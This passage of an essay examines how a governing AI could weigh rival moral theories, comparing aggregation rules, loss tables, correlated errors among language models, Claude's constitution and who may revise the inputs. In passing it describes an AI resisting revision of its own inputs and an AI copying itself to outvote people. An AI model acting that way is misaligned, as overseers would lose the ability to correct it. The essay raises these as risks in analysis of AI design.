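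Giving less weight to a source that disagrees with the rest makes sense for sensors, because a thermometer that disagrees with four others is probably broken. But a moral theory may be the outlier because it is the only one that takes account of harm to a particular victim. The rule also makes the designers' choice of how finely to divide the theories more important, since a family listed in several versions would both outnumber its rivals and lower their weights.

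The rule then combines the adjusted beliefs as though they were independent pieces of evidence. In the simplest case, it multiplies them and rescales the results to sum to 1, so if two sources each assign 0.6 to one of two actions, the combined belief in that action is 0.69. In AMULED, all five judgements come from one language model, so much of their agreement may reflect that model's tendencies.

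The penalty λ is another input, which Dubey and colleagues did vary before settling on 2.5. Yaacov objects that the moral scores affect how the agent pursues its goal but never whether it should. A governing AI that had first learned to expand might expand more considerately, but a high λ could keep it from giving up expansion.

| | Credences | Source of scores | What the builders varied |
|---|---|---|---|
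| Ecoffet and Lehman | Full range tested | Written by hand | Credences, stakes, voting rule, one theory's unit |
| Takeshita and colleagues | Equal | Three trained models | Combined or single theories |
| Dubey and colleagues | Equal | One language model in five roles | Language model, aggregation rule, λ, combined or single theories |

### Letting the models choose the rule

Some designs let a language model choose even the aggregation rule. In *MET* (2026), a study of moral reasoning in several languages, a prompt asks the model to select principles for a given situation. Its options for "moral uncertainty" are to commit to the most defensible theory, compare theories without reducing them to one number, choose the most probable answer, maximise expected value, or choose the least harmful outcome.

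In the resource decision, a model that picks its rule each time could expand one year by following the most probable theory and mix the next by maximising expected value, even if its moral views stayed the same. Rewording a prompt can flip a model's verdict on a case, so it could plausibly flip the choice of rule too. The prompt doesn't remove the regress, because the model still needs some way to choose among the rules, and nobody has written that down.

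Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler propose implementing the moral parliament in software, with AI systems as delegates. This design would leave a transcript of the arguments, but a debate among language models can change their views as well as combine them. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that models shift towards utilitarian judgements when they discuss moral cases in groups. It warns that aligning each model won't be enough to align the group. If a similar shift happened in an automated parliament, the utilitarian delegates would gain influence that the designers had not given them.

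### What deployed models have instead

Nobody has written down a list of moral theories or an aggregation rule for the AI models that people use every day. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published for Anthropic in January, is the document closest to a specification of Claude's values. It encourages Claude to aim for "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions" and doesn't commit it to a fixed ethical framework. Anthropic's summary, *Claude's new constitution*, says the company wants Claude to handle real decisions well "in the context of moral uncertainty and disagreement".

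The newsletter writer rickmossart, in *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an ‘Ongoing Inquiry’*, would have liked firmer guidance from the constitution. "Calibrated" is a hard standard to apply here because nobody can check credences in moral theories against a track record. The constitution contains no credences and no common scale, so a reader can't work out how Claude should weigh the total-welfare view against the rights view.

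The omission is deliberate. Anthropic chose to cultivate judgement that Claude can apply in context rather than have it follow "clear rules and decision procedures", a distinction that an essay in Lawfare quotes from the constitution. This choice avoids the false precision of a credence of 0.48, and it suits Yaacov's view that a new situation can change which considerations matter. But it isn't neutral between moral theories. The essay describes the constitution as a manifesto for virtue ethics, which would be one entry on a designer's list of moral theories, and a committed utilitarian might have preferred a procedure.

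*Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the constitution still has a few hard constraints, including a ban on helping with bioweapons. If a prohibition is not weighed against other considerations, designers don't have to choose a finite penalty for breaking it. They still have to decide which prohibitions to treat this way.

Azar also reports that Anthropic uses the constitution in training, to produce synthetic data and rank the model's responses. Any weight that Claude gives to rival moral views therefore comes from that training and is stored somewhere in its network. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution.

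Some evidence suggests that training can instil a way of moral reasoning that carries over to new cases. *MoralReason* (2025) used 680 ambiguous scenarios with worked reasoning in utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethical terms, and rewarded models both for the decision and for reasoning in the assigned framework. The models learned to apply a framework to scenarios unlike those in training. The task in Claude's constitution is harder, because a grader can check an answer against a named theory but has no similar standard for checking whether it weighs several theories well.

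Models also seem to show less doubt than people do. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), people and language models decided which patient should receive a kidney, with the option of flipping a coin. When the considerations were closely balanced, people often chose the coin flip, but the models rarely did. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues, in *Dropouts in Confidence*, found that lowering models' confidence in moral dilemmas brought their decisions closer to people's. However, a model can hesitate more like a person without having well-founded credences. A model could also be very unsure which theory is true and still answer firmly because one option, such as Mix, does well on all of them.

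Designers who test a deployed model's trade-offs with thousands of choices can learn only the product of each theory's credence and its scale, even if the model's answers are perfectly stable and it really does add up scores. For example, a model that gives total welfare nine times the weight of the rights view might have credences of 0.9 and 0.1 on equal scales, or equal credences and a scale on which total welfare has nine times as much at stake. Models of these two kinds would make identical choices today. If both then met an argument that lowered the odds of total welfare to a ninth of what they had been, both would weigh the two views equally, although only the first had started out nearly certain. An inspector who saw only their choices could not tell which of them had been overconfident.

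## Checking whether the safeguard reduces the error

Designers who set the inputs know more than an inspector who sees only a finished model's choices. They can work out what the AI would choose under different settings before anyone relies on it. They should first compare the design's losses with those of the single-theory design it would replace, then change several inputs at once and check whether the AI's choice stays the same. They also need to know whether mistakes in the inputs are likely to cancel out, and how people could correct those that remain.

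### Comparing losses

For each theory, the designers can calculate how far each option falls below the best one, as a fraction of the gap between the best and the worst.

| If this theory is true | Expand loses | Mix loses | Preserve loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total-welfare view | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| Bounded-value view | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Rights view | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Largest loss | 100% | **40%** | 100% |
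| Average loss, weighted by credence | 52% | **32%** | 56% |

Compared with an AI that pursues total welfare alone, the AI with the safeguard scores 40 points lower in one case and 70 or 100 points higher in the others. It does so because the options include a compromise, Mix, that does fairly well on every listed theory. The safeguard gives no protection against an omitted theory on which Mix is worthless. If the designers would otherwise have built an AI around the rights view, the safeguard changes nothing, because that AI would also choose Mix.

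Decision theorists call these shortfalls regrets, and the rule of choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret is called minimax regret. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) traces the rule to the statistician Leonard Savage, who proposed it in 1951 because he found maximin too pessimistic. A climate study, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), applies it to 100 candidate policies across 100 possible states of the world. The researchers subtracted each policy's score in each state from the best score achievable in that state, then picked the policy with the smallest maximum regret. A policy has no regret in the state they optimised it for, just as a single-theory AI loses nothing if its theory is true.

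The climate researchers could compare regrets across states because they measured welfare the same way in each, but moral theories have no shared measure. A percentage loss within one theory doesn't need a common scale, since Mix loses 40% on the total-welfare view however the designers rescale that view's scores. But anyone who calls that loss less serious than a 100% loss on the bounded-value view assumes that the distance from best to worst matters equally on both views. Szabo and colleagues call this kind of claim a unit comparison, because it involves dividing a gain on one theory by a gain on another.

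With the raw scores, the largest regrets are 10 for Expand, 40 for Mix and 100 for Preserve, so minimax regret favours Expand. If the other two theories have equal ranges, the rule favours Mix only when the total-welfare view's range is less than 2.5 times theirs. Adding Ruin would also cut Mix's loss on the total-welfare view from 40% to 4%. On every scale, Expand is the worst of the original three options on two of the listed theories, and Mix isn't the worst on any.

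Designers should also look for disasters that only the safeguard makes possible. An AI that followed only the total-welfare view would never choose Ruin. On the 0-to-1 scale set by the original three options, Ruin scores −9 on that view and 0 on the other two. But an AI with a credence of 0.001 in another theory would choose Ruin if that theory scored it above about 5,000. Limiting how much one improbable theory can add to an option's overall score would prevent this.

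### Changing several inputs at once

A design can pass every test that changes one input and still fail when two inputs are wrong together. When the AI uses the 0-to-1 scores, gives total welfare a credence of 0.48 and uses expected choiceworthiness as its rule, it chooses Mix. It still chooses Mix if the credence rises to 0.60 or if the designers switch to the Borda rule, but it chooses Expand if both change.

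The table varies the credence, the scale and the rule together, with the rights view fixed at 0.10.

| Rule and scale | Total welfare at 0.35 | At 0.48 | At 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness, 0-to-1 or variance | Mix | Mix | Mix |
| Expected choiceworthiness, raw scores | Expand | Expand | Expand |
| Minimax regret, 0-to-1 or variance | Mix | Mix | Mix |
| Minimax regret, raw scores | Expand | Expand | Expand |
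| Borda, any scale | Preserve | Mix | Expand |
| Most probable theory, any scale | Preserve | Expand | Expand |

Three credences, three scales and four rules make 36 combinations. Mix wins 15, Expand wins 15 and Preserve wins 6.

The share of combinations that Mix wins depends on which combinations the designers list, so 42% is not the probability that Mix is right. If they drop the raw scores because nobody defends them, Mix wins 14 of the remaining 24 combinations, or 58%. If they then add Nash bargaining, with each theory's worst score as the disagreement point, Mix wins 20 of 30, or 67%. The share rises even though the designers have learned nothing about morality. Treating the share as a probability gives every listed combination equal credence, which repeats the mistake of giving equal credence to every listed theory.

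Even an option that won every combination might well not be the best. Mix is best only on the rights view, so by the designers' credences it has a 10% chance of being best.

On the 0-to-1 and variance scales, Mix loses only under the Borda rule and the rule of following the most probable theory, neither of which depends on how much better one option is than another. Designers who have good reasons to reject those two rules and the raw scores don't need to settle whether the credence should be 0.35 or 0.60.

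#### A parliament for charitable spending

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built a public tool that runs this kind of test on charitable projects. Users fill a moral parliament with delegates for different worldviews. Each worldview has an attitude to risk and a weight from 0 to 1 for each of several considerations, such as the welfare of fish or future people. The user then picks a rule, and the tool uses it to divide a budget among hypothetical projects.

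The team used a 2019 survey to model the effective altruism community, a movement of people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Two-thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of various kinds. They had nine projects to choose from, three each in global health and development, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes.

| Rule | Where the money went |
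|---|---|
| Most probable worldview | Preventing catastrophes |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI risk |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | Several areas, with little for standard global health projects |
| Moral marketplace and Nash bargaining | The widest spread |

In a moral marketplace, each worldview spends its own share of the budget. The credences were the same in every row. Some of the contrast arises because ranked-choice voting always gives the whole budget to one project. The team also assumed that extra money does less and less good in any one project, which favors splitting the budget among projects, though they report the same general pattern without that assumption.

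The results also depended on factual estimates. One project, the Cassandra Fund, would raise public awareness of threats to human survival. With every worldview equally represented, it did poorly under expected choiceworthiness, Nash bargaining and approval voting. When the team multiplied the assumed size of the project's benefits by ten, it became a favourite under the first two rules but not under approval voting. A test for a governing AI would therefore have to vary forecasts along with the moral inputs.

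The Rethink Priorities team spent many hours discussing the tool's settings and found it hard to agree, although they built it mainly for teaching and little was at stake. In a version about animal welfare, the Borda rule and ranked-choice voting both picked shrimp. Both rules used the same contentious estimates of how likely each species is to be sentient and how much welfare it can have, so their agreement does not confirm the estimates or correct any errors in them.

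### When errors cancel

Averaging several estimates reduces error only to the extent that the estimates go wrong independently. Suppose n estimates of the same quantity are equally noisy, each with variance σ², and any two have errors with correlation r. The variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The table shows the standard deviation of the average as a percentage of that of a single estimate.

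| Correlation between errors | 3 estimates | 10 estimates | Unlimited estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 32% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 53% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 93% | 91% | 89% |

With a correlation of 0.8, three estimates are worth about 1.15 independent ones, and adding more never raises this above 1.25. The formula also applies only if the errors average out to zero. If every estimate is 10 points too high, the average will also be 10 points too high.

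This applies to some of the safeguard's inputs. Mix deserves 7 on the bounded-value view, and the AI switches to Expand if the designers score it below about 2.2. If one team's score is normally distributed around 7 with a standard deviation of 3, the chance that it is low enough to cause the switch is about 5%. Averaging three teams' scores reduces that chance to 0.3% if their errors are independent, but only to about 4% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8.

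The formula doesn't describe averaging across moral theories, because the total-welfare and bounded-value views aren't noisy measurements of the same quantity. If either is true, the other is false. When Mix protects against a false theory, it does so by limiting the loss, which doesn't require the theories' errors to cancel.

#### Shared training and shared designers

If a designer asks several language models for scores or credences, the models' errors will probably be highly correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 forecasting questions with known answers. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, while earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so averaging their forecasts would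 leave a bias of about 11 points.

Some of this correlation comes from the questions. When something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) similarly argues that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one expected, and that many models will naturally fail on the same hard questions.

Multiple-choice tests give a clearer baseline, because models that err independently should often pick different wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models on questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from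 different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that errors become more similar as models become more capable. Replacing three weak models with three strong ones may therefore improve scores but make the check less independent.

Using one model to grade another doesn't solve the problem. Kim and colleagues found that a judge model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it had given the same wrong answers itself.

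These studies concern questions with known answers, which moral questions lack, so the evidence about values is less direct. Russo (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared models with people on 1,618 real dilemmas and found that the models drew on a narrower set of values. The models matched people's judgements when people largely agreed, but much less well when people were divided. A governing AI would need the safeguard most in those divided cases. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* reports that each company's larger and more capable models were further from the human baseline. The baseline may itself be wrong, so this doesn't show that the models are wrong. But if several models move away from it for the same reason, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

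Adding a survey of people may not provide an independent check either. Spiro found that people's forecasting biases before ChatGPT's release closely resembled the models' biases across five subject areas, and suggests that the models inherited them from human writing. Five areas are too few to prove this. But if something similar is true of moral judgement, a prejudice that is common among the people surveyed will also be common in the models' answers.

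A single team can also make errors in different inputs that reinforce each other. Suppose a team that likes growth sets the credence in total welfare at 0.58 instead of 0.48 and lowers the credence in the bounded-value view by the same amount. With the 0-to-1 scores, the AI still chooses Mix. It also chooses Mix if the team keeps the credence at 0.48 but makes the stakes on the total-welfare view 1.6 times as large. If the team makes both changes, the AI chooses Expand. Having separate groups set the credences and the scale would help, provided the groups don't share an enthusiasm for growth.

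### Whether the problem has only moved

A critic can accept all of these tests and still object that the designers have only moved the problem. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, makes this case against a popular way of setting the inputs, which is to have an AI follow the combined ethical views of society. Society has no single combined view, he argues, so designers have to make three kinds of ethical choice before the AI can start:

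- Standing: whose views count. About a quarter of all people are under 15. Future generations could vastly outnumber everyone alive, and an AI with a vote could copy itself until it outvoted everyone else.
- Measurement: how to find out what those views are. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh the future against the present, with annual discount rates from −6% to infinity. At −6%, a benefit a century away counts nearly 500 times as much as the same benefit today. At an infinite rate, it counts for nothing. Some of the variation reflects different kinds of benefit, such as money and health, but much of it seems to come from the method of measurement.
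- Aggregation: how to combine the views. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it, so a persistent minority taught it to be obscene. Counting each person once might have prevented that, but a majority can also oppress a minority.

In the resource decision, most of the people who would benefit from Expand don't exist yet. If the designers take their credences from a survey of living people, they have already decided who has standing.

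Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue similarly that combining people's views can't replace moral reasoning and "merely relocates it", often where it is harder to see. (Seth Baum wrote the 2020 paper.) Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, makes a related point about normalisation, weighting and moral parliaments. He finds that each contains some version of the problem of setting an exchange rate between competing goals.

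These arguments show that designers can't avoid ethical choices, but they don't show that an AI with a single theory would do better. Seth Baum says that the same questions arise for an AI with a predetermined theory. For example, someone has to tell a utilitarian AI whether to count animals and future generations. Baum also accepts that using society's views can reduce how far designers impose their own.

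Moving an error to new inputs is worthwhile if those inputs are easier to get right, or if mistakes in them do less harm. In the resource decision, the credences are easier to get right, because designers using the safeguard only have to put the credence in total welfare somewhere within a wide range, whereas designers of a single-theory AI have to name the true theory. The case for the list of theories is weaker, because nobody can be sure of noticing an omission, but a single-theory design has the same problem, since it includes only one theory. The scale is the hardest case. The AI chooses Mix for any ratio within a roughly thirteenfold range, but there is little evidence about whether the true ratio, if there is one, lies in that range.

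The harm from a bad input matters as much as its probability. Suppose the designers make a serious mistake with probability e, and the mistake causes the AI to choose Preserve. By the credence-weighted losses above, the safeguard still beats Expand unless e is more than about 0.83. If the mistake causes the AI to choose Ruin, the safeguard is worse than Expand once e exceeds about 0.04. Designers should therefore work harder to prevent disastrous mistakes than to refine a credence from 0.48 to 0.46.

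This calculation can't convince a critic who rejects the 0-to-1 scale, because it relies on that scale. With the raw scores, Expand has the lower average loss even if the designers make no further mistakes. The claim that the new inputs are easier to get right therefore needs separate support for each input, and that support is still missing for the scale.

### Who may revise the inputs

A bad input does less damage if people can replace it later. Baum and Slavkovik allow for combining people's views, but conclude that, without moral consensus, the best available method makes its assumptions explicit, allows scrutiny and stays open to revision. MacAskill similarly thinks that committing now to one vision of the ideal future would be a great mistake. He proposes aiming first for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to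 be. Plausibly, many moral views could flourish there and many futures would still be possible.

Some policies make revision pointless. A society that preserves its resources can expand later, but one that has used everything can't go back. Suppose the AI could wait for a generation, at a cost of 10% of whatever value it achieves afterwards. There is a chance q that people will by then have discovered which theory is true, and otherwise the AI will choose Mix. On the 0-to-1 scale, waiting is worth

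0.9 × (q + 0.68 × (1 − q))

This beats choosing Mix now if q is above about 0.24. But people may become confident in a theory without having discovered that it is true.

An AI could also ask for human supervision when the joint test gives conflicting answers. Eckersley lists this among the things an AI might do when it can't rank its options, along with searching for a clearly better option and doing nothing. In the resource decision, doing nothing means choosing Preserve, so it isn't neutral. Searching is more promising, because a new compromise that lost only 20% on every theory would win under more combinations than Mix does.

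The AI shouldn't control the revisions itself, because it has a reason to resist them. The company that built it can correct a coding error, but may profit from some policies more than others. An elected government has a better claim to change the credences, but could do so just before a decision in order to get the policy it wants. A long delay between a revision and the first decision it affects would make this harder, as would a requirement to publish the joint test before and after the change.

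If the inputs come from the population, changing the population changes them. Seth Baum has since studied how people could manipulate standing, measurement and aggregation. According to *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, a summary from his research institute, GCRI, they might even try to reshape society through fertility policy or genocide. He thinks preventing this requires ethics to distinguish good attempts at influence from bad ones and governance to act on the distinction. A governing AI that updated its credences from yearly surveys would give every faction a reason to increase its numbers or silence its opponents. Less frequent updates would weaken that incentive but let mistakes last longer.

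Somebody also has to decide who may revise the inputs. Baum points out that women in the United States and other countries first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. The original list of voters was unjust, and the people on it were able to correct it. But women could campaign for the change, whereas future generations and animals depend entirely on others to make their case.
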